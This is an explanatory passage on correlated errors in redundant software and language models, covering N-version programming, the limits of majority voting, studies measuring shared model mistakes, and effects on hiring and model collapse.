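### Programs that failed together

Errors can be correlated even when nobody has copied. Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have separate teams write the same program, then run all the versions and use the majority's output. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

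Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

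Eckhardt and Lee had already offered the explanation, described in Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), that some inputs are hard for every program. The chance that two programs both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure rates across inputs. Suppose nine tenths of inputs never cause a failure, and each program independently fails on a tenth of the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs, so independence predicts that both will fail on 0.01%. In fact, both fail on 0.1%, ten times as often, because all their failures fall among the same hard inputs. Hard inputs affect programs much as a drought affects species with similar needs.

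The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that programs written by deliberately different methods could in principle do better than independent ones, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

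Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a majority of three would have failed less than once. Correlation therefore removed about a third of the theoretical benefit, but voting cut failures by two thirds, which is a large gain. Results varied widely among trios, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed.

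### The error that more models cannot remove

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how far shared difficulty limits an ensemble that answers yes-or-no questions. They assume that all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated. The argument has four steps:

1. Each model gets a score on each question, and answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the models and reflects how easy the question is. The rest is chance, independent for each model. Both parts follow a bell curve, and the common part's share of the score's variance is the latent correlation, ρ.
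2. For a question of given difficulty, the models err independently, each with the same probability. With an unlimited number of models, the share that answer wrongly equals that probability.
3. The majority is therefore wrong on exactly those questions where each model is more likely to be wrong than right.
4. If a is the accuracy of each model, the share of such questions is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

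Suppose each model is 80% accurate and the latent correlation is 0.5. The lowest 20% of a bell curve lies more than 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. Dividing 0.84 by √0.5 gives 1.19, and about 12% of the curve lies more than 1.19 standard deviations below the mean. Combining an unlimited number of models would therefore lower the error only from 20% to about 12%.

| Latent correlation | Error of one model | Error of an unlimited number of models |
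|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the votes is more accurate than taking the majority. Three independent models, each 80% accurate, would have a majority error of 10.4%, which is slightly lower than the error of the unlimited ensemble at a latent correlation of 0.5.

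Comparing which questions two models get wrong would give a lower correlation than the latent one, only about 0.3 in this example. Using 0.3 in the formula by mistake would give a minimum error of 6%, about half the true value.

Real models differ in accuracy and in how closely their errors match, so the formula is only a rough guide to any particular ensemble. Turkmen and colleagues used a version that gives each pair of models its own correlation, and fitted it to 12 language models' answers to medical questions. The fitted version closely reproduced how often any given number of models were wrong together. This matters because pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often most of a group will fail at once.

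### Harvests add up, but answers do not

The growth of each plant in a meadow adds to the total without anyone having to combine it. But when several models answer the same question, someone has to combine their answers by voting or averaging, or select one of them, and the benefit of having several models depends on the method chosen.

If three independent models are each 80% accurate, picking one of their answers at random gives an error rate of 20%, and a majority vote gives 10.4%. If someone can reliably recognise a correct answer, the group fails only when all three models are wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time. The 12% minimum applies to votes without such a check, because a perfect check needs only one right answer.

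Selection resembles the dominance case in Yachi and Loreau's model, where the species that does best in the current conditions takes over the plot. Competition in a meadow can produce this result without anyone knowing which species is best, but selecting among models requires someone to find out which answer is right. Engineers can check a program by running it on test cases, but nobody can check a forecast until the event has happened.

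Mistakes add up when people use models separately. If a thousand hospitals each rely on one model and never compare answers, patients bear the sum of all the errors. Using a variety of equally accurate models across the hospitals would make a year with very many mistakes less likely, but it would not reduce the average number.

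## Whether different language models make the same mistakes

The formulas for combining models assume that the correlation between their errors is already known. For language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, researchers have tried to measure this correlation by giving many models the same questions and comparing which questions each gets wrong.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers to the multiple-choice questions behind two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

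| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. The newest models Kim and colleagues name are from the Llama 3.2 generation, released in 2024.

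The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a good exam question. Suppose a question's three wrong options attract 75%, 15% and 10% of the wrong answers. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong will agree 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60%, of the time. The HELM average could therefore arise without any connection between the models. Tempting options are a less plausible explanation for the most extreme pairs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them.

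More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies pick the same wrong option 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. In the Hugging Face data, the same increase in both models' accuracy adds 5 points, less than a shared company (7) or a shared base architecture (8).

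Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they are independent, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

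Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. Zero means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

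Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, since companies often build new models from their old ones. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups.

Shared mistakes also make models worse at checking one another. When Goel and colleagues had models grade written answers without an answer key, the models gave higher marks to those that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

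### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from about 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

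Much of the 0.77 correlation could come from the way Spiro calculated the errors. Each model's error on a question depends on the outcome, which is the same for all three. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each says roughly 50% every time, varying independently with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If half the events happen, the variance of each forecaster's errors is 0.25 + 0.01 and the covariance is 0.25, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts are uncorrelated. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, not from people answering these questions.

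The averages are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the likelihood of events by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The Metaculus community's average squared error was about half that of the best model, so many of the models' misses were avoidable, at least for people following the news.

### Shared weaknesses or hard questions?

If some questions are harder than others, models will tend to fail on the same ones even if they have nothing else in common, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. The table shows two models that answer independently on a test where half the questions are easy and half are hard.

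| | Each model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard questions | 55% | 30.25% |
| All questions | 30% | 15.25% |

If two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions made errors independently across the whole test, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. The actual figure is 15.25%, an error correlation of 0.30. Within each half of the test, however, the correlation is zero.

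Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with this in mind. They took their null model, the calculation of what independent models would do, from the theory behind standardised exams:

probability of a correct answer = Φ(a × θ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. (Φ again converts a score into a proportion of a bell curve.) They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the calculation also allows for tempting wrong options. After fitting it to the data, they subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result and correlated what was left between models.

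The models looked strongly correlated when every question was given the same difficulty, much as they do under the assumptions of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues. Letting difficulty vary removed most of the excess correlation, which became slightly negative for some pairs.

Nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so Jo and colleagues had to infer it from how many models got the question wrong, which can make models look more independent than they are. Suppose the data consist of ten copies of one model, so that all ten get each question right or all ten get it wrong. The calculation will rate the questions they get right as extremely easy and the rest as extremely hard. It will then predict every answer perfectly and leave nothing to correlate, so the ten identical models will look independent. If the data also include ten different models that answer some of the hard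 questions correctly, the calculation will rate those questions as medium difficulty, and the copies' shared failures will show up as correlated errors.

This happened with real models when Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's. The correlations looked like noise, although the models probably share much of their design and training data. The correlations appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 40 versions of one simple method for predicting people's incomes, which looked independent until the researchers added programs that worked differently.

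Jo and colleagues also prove that a null model with enough hidden traits can account for any pattern of shared errors. An analyst therefore has to use grounds other than fit to decide which kinds of agreement do not count as evidence of uniformity. Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data cannot settle the question, because the models differ almost entirely along a single scale of ability. The Hugging Face models are more varied and form two clusters, which correspond more closely to who built the models than to any type of question. The researchers accept this as evidence of some real uniformity.

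The dispute matters less to someone who just needs a right answer. In the table above, when one model is wrong, the other is wrong 51% of the time instead of 30%, which makes it less useful as a second opinion whether the cause is difficulty or a common flaw. But the remedy depends on the cause. A model built differently may get the question right if the first two share a blind spot from their training, but if the question is hard for every model, the user needs a better model or a human expert.

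It also matters whether models give the same wrong answer, because comparing their answers reveals an error only when the answers differ. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models of autumn 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 everyday calculations. The models often failed on the same tasks, with correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65, but made different types of error. When asked for a bank balance after 18 months of compound interest, three of the five gave three different wrong amounts, all within $17 of the right one.

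### The models of 2026

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, for 400 pairs in which the preferred response was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Five small open models tested on the same pairs had an accuracy of 66% and an error correlation of only 0.20. The trend that Goel and colleagues found in 2025 seems to have continued.

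Hossain and colleagues also tried to rule out difficulty as an explanation, measuring it with the small models so that they did not have to infer it from the models under test. The adjustment hardly changed the average correlation across six leading models (these three and three versions of Gemini), which went from 0.465 to 0.467. However, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small models. Difficulty for small models is therefore a poor guide to difficulty for leading ones, so this adjustment could not have removed much.

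Another possibility is that the leading models were sometimes right and the answer key was wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check 308 apparent errors on six physics tests. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to real mistakes by the model. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, the question set behind the Hugging Face results, reappear in later tests built from it.

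A few wrong answers in a test's answer key can make the errors of accurate models look highly correlated. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of questions, and two models answer all of those correctly, so both are marked wrong. On the remaining questions, each model independently makes mistakes 3% of the time. Both models will score about 92%, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.62, slightly more than Hossain and colleagues measured. As models improve, wrong answers in the key account for a growing share of their apparent errors, which could explain part of the trend towards more similar mistakes. The effect is much smaller for weaker models. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among their small models rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

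The format of the questions can also hide shared failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large group of models 79 graduate-level science questions twice, once as multiple choice and once without the options. At least one model got each multiple-choice question right, but without the options, 10 of the 79 questions were missed by every model. If fifty models guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right by luck. Most of the research described so far used multiple choice, so it probably understates how often a whole group of models fails in ordinary use. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems without options, and 17 of the problems (5.2%) were missed by all 67. These models came from 21 companies and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

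### A measure borrowed from ecology

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, apply the ecologists' idea of response diversity to models that can do the same task. They wanted to use ordinary text to predict which models would fail on different questions, without knowing how companies had built them. They collected about 190,000 responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, ranging from the older GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6, and compared the models in three steps:

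1. They compressed pairs of responses, as a zip program would. If C is the compressed length, the distance between responses x and y is [C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y). Two responses that compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,800 together have a distance of 800/1,200, or 0.67. Responses with many patterns in common compress well together, so their distance is smaller.
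2. Texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters in similar proportions. The researchers therefore scrambled the order of the bytes in every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled texts did not predict.
3. They checked whether this remainder predicted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests.

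Pairs of models whose text differed more failed together less often. The rank correlation between text difference and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten tests, but clearly different from zero on only four.

This association is modest. Squaring −0.216 gives about 0.05, so differences in text account for about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank on shared failure. The excess of shared wrong answers, on a scale where zero is chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou's estimate of chance allows for tempting wrong answers but not for how hard each question is, so difficulty may inflate both figures.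 Difficulty seems less likely to explain why the more different pairs failed together less.

When the researchers simply sorted pairs by similarity of meaning, shared failure was about 0.14 in both the most and the least similar groups, so similarity of meaning did not predict shared failure. Readers mostly notice meaning, so they could misjudge which pairs fail together. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds that current models say similar things in different words.

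The method resembles estimating a plant's drought tolerance from its leaves instead of waiting for a drought. As with the leaves, the prediction holds only on average, so a particular pair of models can produce different-looking text and still fail on the same questions. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of models chosen this way gives better answers.

### Why models might err alike

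The most popular explanation for shared mistakes is probably that companies train their models on much of the same public text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from different companies on ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 items. Independent models would fail together that often only if each were wrong on nearly half of the items, which is no better than guessing. The study attributes the shared mistakes to gaps and biases in web text. But it has the same problem that Jo and colleagues describe, because questions about obscure scripts are also hard, and difficulty alone could make the models fail together.

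In Spiro's forecasts, human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 varied by topic in much the same way as the models' later errors, with a correlation of 0.87. That would make sense if the models had picked up human biases from what people wrote, but the correlation is based on only five topics.

It is less clear at which stage of training the similarity arises. Companies first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that fine-tuning could reveal and amplify uniform output but not introduce it, and that prompts alone could bring it out in models without any fine-tuning. This suggests that the similarity arises in the first stage, although they studied open-ended writing rather than errors. However, Goel and colleagues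 found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models 100 steps of preference training, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, by 0.02. Companies train for far longer, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of their training.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, should also spread mistakes, much as exchanging eggs between hatcheries makes salmon populations alike. There is little direct evidence for this. Distillation or some other common origin might have produced the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models and the clusters of related models on Hugging Face, but none of these studies compared distilled models with otherwise similar ones trained from scratch.

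In Chen's data, models from the same company share only slightly more errors than models from different companies. The correlations are 0.53 within companies and 0.46 between them on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Hossain and colleagues found no real difference among leading models, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found none among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. The main cause of shared errors therefore seems to be something that affects the whole industry, such as common training text, hard questions or faulty answer keys, rather than family ties between models. Buying from a second company does little to avoid these problems.

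Nearly all leading models also use the same basic design, the transformer. Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that switching to Mamba, an alternative design, may not be enough to make errors more varied. Some researchers also think that different models are converging on similar ways of representing information internally. This similarity is weak evidence about why models make the same mistakes, because much of it must come from their design and not from anything they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models scored even higher on a measure of this similarity than trained ones (0.86 compared with 0.61).

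## What combining language models does to reliability in tests

Shared mistakes limit the gain from pooling models' answers but rarely eliminate it. In tests, a vote is usually more accurate than the average model in the group and often less accurate than the best one.

### Votes against the best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the weakest 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. The models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so the paper's conclusion that voting "does not help" is too strong. A lawyer who didn't know which model was best would have done better trusting the vote than picking a model at random.

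They attribute the vote's failure to shared errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal ability probably mattered too, because the vote counted the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. That is poor evidence of untapped knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

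Small groups of strong models don't reliably outperform their best member. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested all 4,060 possible trios of 30 models on 356 questions. The majority vote beat the trio's best member in only 10% of trios. As in comparisons with the best monoculture, choosing the best member after seeing the results favours it. When the best member was picked using half of the questions and compared with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of trios.

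In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) had five small models decide which of about 65,000 Linux software packages involve cryptography. They estimated that the five gave as much information as 1.6 independent models. The number of "yes" votes per package had a variance of 1.17, about 3.1 times the 0.38 for independent voters, and five divided by 3.1 is about 1.6.

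This calculation counts agreement on right answers as redundancy too, so it doesn't show how often the models made the same mistakes.

The scores on 390 packages that the researchers checked by hand are more useful. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged packages that were relevant with the share of relevant packages that were flagged. The vote at first scored lower than the best single model, but it scored slightly higher after the researchers tailored the instructions to each model.

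| Test | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models (accuracy) | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Software, five small models (F1) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Software, same models with tailored instructions (F1) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Software, four larger online models (F1) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The vote's lead in the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Hirsch and colleagues used the same 390 packages to improve the instructions and to test the result, so the scores in the third row are probably somewhat too high.

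### Thirty estimates worth little more than one

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested how much averaging improves numerical estimates, where an answer that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Fifteen models gave rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

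Suppose the true value is 1,000 and a model answers 80,000, then 100,000, then 125,000. The researchers averaged on a logarithmic scale, which gives 100,000 here. The average is still a hundred times too high, because the model makes nearly the same mistake every time. For N answers, the expected squared error is

μ² + A + B/N,

where μ is the model's overall bias, A is how much its average error varies from question to question, and B is how much its answers to a single question vary. More answers shrink only the last term. For the median model, A made up about 91% of A + B, so by the formula for the effective number, thirty answers were worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1 independent ones.

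Letting the copies discuss their answers made them agree without making them much more accurate. After the copies had seen one another's estimates for two rounds, the spread within teams of five had fallen by 93%, but A had hardly changed.

A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of just one of them. But none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models were fairly small, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning, so leading models might gain more or less from averaging.

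### Choosing and weighting the members

Turkmen and colleagues advise choosing models for the information they provide together instead of taking the most accurate ones. If three models are each 85% accurate but always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also 85% accurate. A majority vote of three models that are each 78% accurate but err independently is right 87.6% of the time.

Real models are never that independent, and simple measures of disagreement can lead people to choose the wrong ones. In Donghwan Kim's data, trios that disagreed more tended to gain less from voting. Weak models disagree with strong ones because they are often wrong, so high disagreement was mostly a sign of weak members. Among trios of similar accuracy, those with fewer shared errors gained more. Someone choosing models should therefore compare only models that are about equally good, and look for those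 that share few mistakes on questions with known answers.

In the estimation tests, the accuracy of a team's members mattered far more than the independence of their errors. Across teams that mixed five models, the team's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error and −0.10 with how closely their errors matched. The models differed so much in accuracy that independence could make little difference.

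A weighted combination of models can use a weak model's information without giving it equal weight. Douven asked 15 models for the probabilities of events on the prediction market Manifold, and trained a simple statistical formula on 160 past questions to weight their answers. On 94 later questions, whose outcomes the models could not have seen in training, the formula's average squared error was 0.241, lower than the 0.313 for the plain average of the models and lower than that of any individual model.

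The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the others' (rank correlation 0.48) and were almost unrelated to accuracy. Nine models got negative weights, so a higher probability from any of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven takes these results as evidence that combining models helps because their errors differ, not because it finds the best forecaster. But with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could fairly easily arise by chance.

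Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so most of the improvement over the plain average could have come from making less confident forecasts. The formula was closer to the outcome than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a few large improvements. On the original set of 208 questions, the plain average had about twice the error of the human market, even using the market's prices from the models' latest training date. The models could not search for news, which probably held them back.

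### Asking one model in several ways

A user can also keep one model and vary the wording of the question. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) had a model reword yes-or-no questions in three ways. They compared a vote over one model's answers to the three versions with a vote over three models' answers to the same version. Among OpenAI's models, the vote over versions scored on average 1.4 percentage points below the best single version, and the vote over models scored 3.7 points below the best single model. Among Meta's Llama models, the vote over versions scored 11 points above the best single version, and the vote over models scored 11 points below the best single model.

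The Llama result is hard to accept as an effect of voting. On one set of questions, Llama 2 answered only 8% to 10% correctly in each of three rewordings, so at most 27% of the questions could have had a right answer among the three, yet the recorded score for the vote is 39%. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the way the software extracted "yes" or "no" from the replies. The GPT-4 results are more believable but less impressive, since on two of the three question sets it did better when asked once, directly, than with voting. All of these models are now old.

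A fact-checking experiment gives better evidence that repetition can help a little. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. A small model from the Qwen family judged 186 claims correctly. Taking the majority verdict from five readings, with the evidence in a different order each time, raised that to 196. The gain of 3.3 percentage points has a 95% interval of 0.3 to 6.7.

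### A second model as a checker

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested whether a second stage could correct a first verdict. In this stage, models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and another model, the auditor, judged what each quotation established without being told what the quotation was meant to show. If the second stage reached a decision, its verdict replaced the first.

The table shows the results when a larger Qwen model gave the first verdict and proposed the quotations. The similarity score compares the second stage's mistakes with the first stage's. Like Goel and colleagues' CAPA measure, it is 0 when the mistakes overlap only as much as expected from the stages' accuracy alone.

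| Auditor | Similarity of mistakes | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage | – | 156 |
| The same large Qwen model | 0.43 | 176 |
| A Gemma model from Google | 0.54 | 177 |
| The small Qwen model | 0.34 | 186 |

Switching to another company's model brought almost no further benefit, whereas a smaller model from the same family added ten correct verdicts. As first judges, the large Qwen model and the Gemma model made very similar mistakes (0.78), more similar than those of the two Qwen models (0.52). Both large models often answered that there was not enough evidence, while the small one gave a definite verdict more often. The benefit therefore came from a difference in caution, which a buyer could not have learned from the makers' names.

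Pavlíček and colleagues call this pattern "an observation and not a law", because they tested only six arrangements. The best result in the table only matches what the small Qwen model achieved alone, at far lower cost. So combining a weak judge with a suitable checker can look very successful even when replacing the judge would have worked as well.

### When nobody pools the answers

Employers each decide whom to interview rather than voting together, so an applicant rejected by one can try another. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued that algorithmic monoculture, in which many such decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can harm the employers themselves. If a shared algorithm underrates a good applicant, every employer overlooks the same person, whereas employers who judged independently would have several chances to notice the mistake.

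Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models, 60 real résumés and 30 job descriptions. In each market, all firms had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model rated highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. If all the firms had used a single model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still excluded far more applicants than independent decisions would.

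Exclusion alone doesn't show that the models were wrong, because twenty perfect judges of the same job would also agree on the best quarter and reject everyone else. The important figure is the number of suitable people every firm rejects, but this part of the simulation did not measure suitability.

It also ignored the number of vacancies. The computer scientists Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argue that uniformity can benefit applicants on average once vacancies are taken into account. Suppose two firms each have one job and there are four applicants, each equally likely to prefer either firm. Each firm offers its job to the applicant it rates highest and moves down its list if that person refuses.

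1. If both firms use the same ranking, the top applicant gets two offers and takes the preferred job. The second applicant gets the other job, which is the preferred one half of the time. On average, 75% of those hired get the job they prefer.
2. If the firms rank applicants independently, they usually make their offers to different people. Each of those people has only one offer and takes it. On average, only 56% of those hired get the job they prefer.

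In both cases, two people get jobs and two don't. Uniformity gives the successful applicants more choice without reducing the number hired.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave each of 30 firms one vacancy. Applicants who found jobs liked them most when all firms used the same model and least when firms chose at random. A single model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

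An average over applicants can still hide unfairness. If a shared model underrates people with unusual careers, the same people may be rejected in every round of hiring, whereas unrelated mistakes would affect different people each time. The wider choice that successful applicants get does not help those who are repeatedly rejected.

Of the arrangements that used language models, a single randomly chosen model was the worst for the firms, because the applicants whom humans rated highest were less likely to find jobs. The best results came from using the latest model from each of five companies. Those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

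### Models trained on one another's output

Models also affect one another through the text they leave on the internet, which companies may use to train later models. Repeated training on such text can make a model worse, a decline that researchers call model collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models slow this decline compared with one. They measured diversity with an index that ecologists use to count the effective number of species:

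D = exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ),

where wᵢ is each model's share of the group. The sum, with its minus sign, is the same expression that MacArthur used in 1955 to describe food webs. Four models with equal shares give a D of 4, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, D is only about 2.6.

Hodel and West divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its part. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies for the next round of training. After each round, the researchers measured how well the copies predicted real Wikipedia text.

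A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the real text, but it quickly got worse. Over ten rounds, groups of four did best on average. Groups of sixteen started poorly, since each copy was trained on little real text, but improved over time. With a model nearly three times as large, the best group size over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the differences between groups but hardly changed which size was best.

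The ecological index adds little here because all the models had equal shares, so D was just the number of models and would have been the same if they had remained identical. Increasing the number of models also reduced the amount of machine-written text each one trained on per round. If that text is harmful, training on less of it should help even if the models do not differ. Hodel and West accept that this is part of the explanation, but they think exchange also helps, because one model's output can contain something that another has not learned. Their further tests suggest that the amount of text cannot explain the whole difference. The models had at most about 350 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the best number of models in the experiment is not a guide to how many companies should train models.
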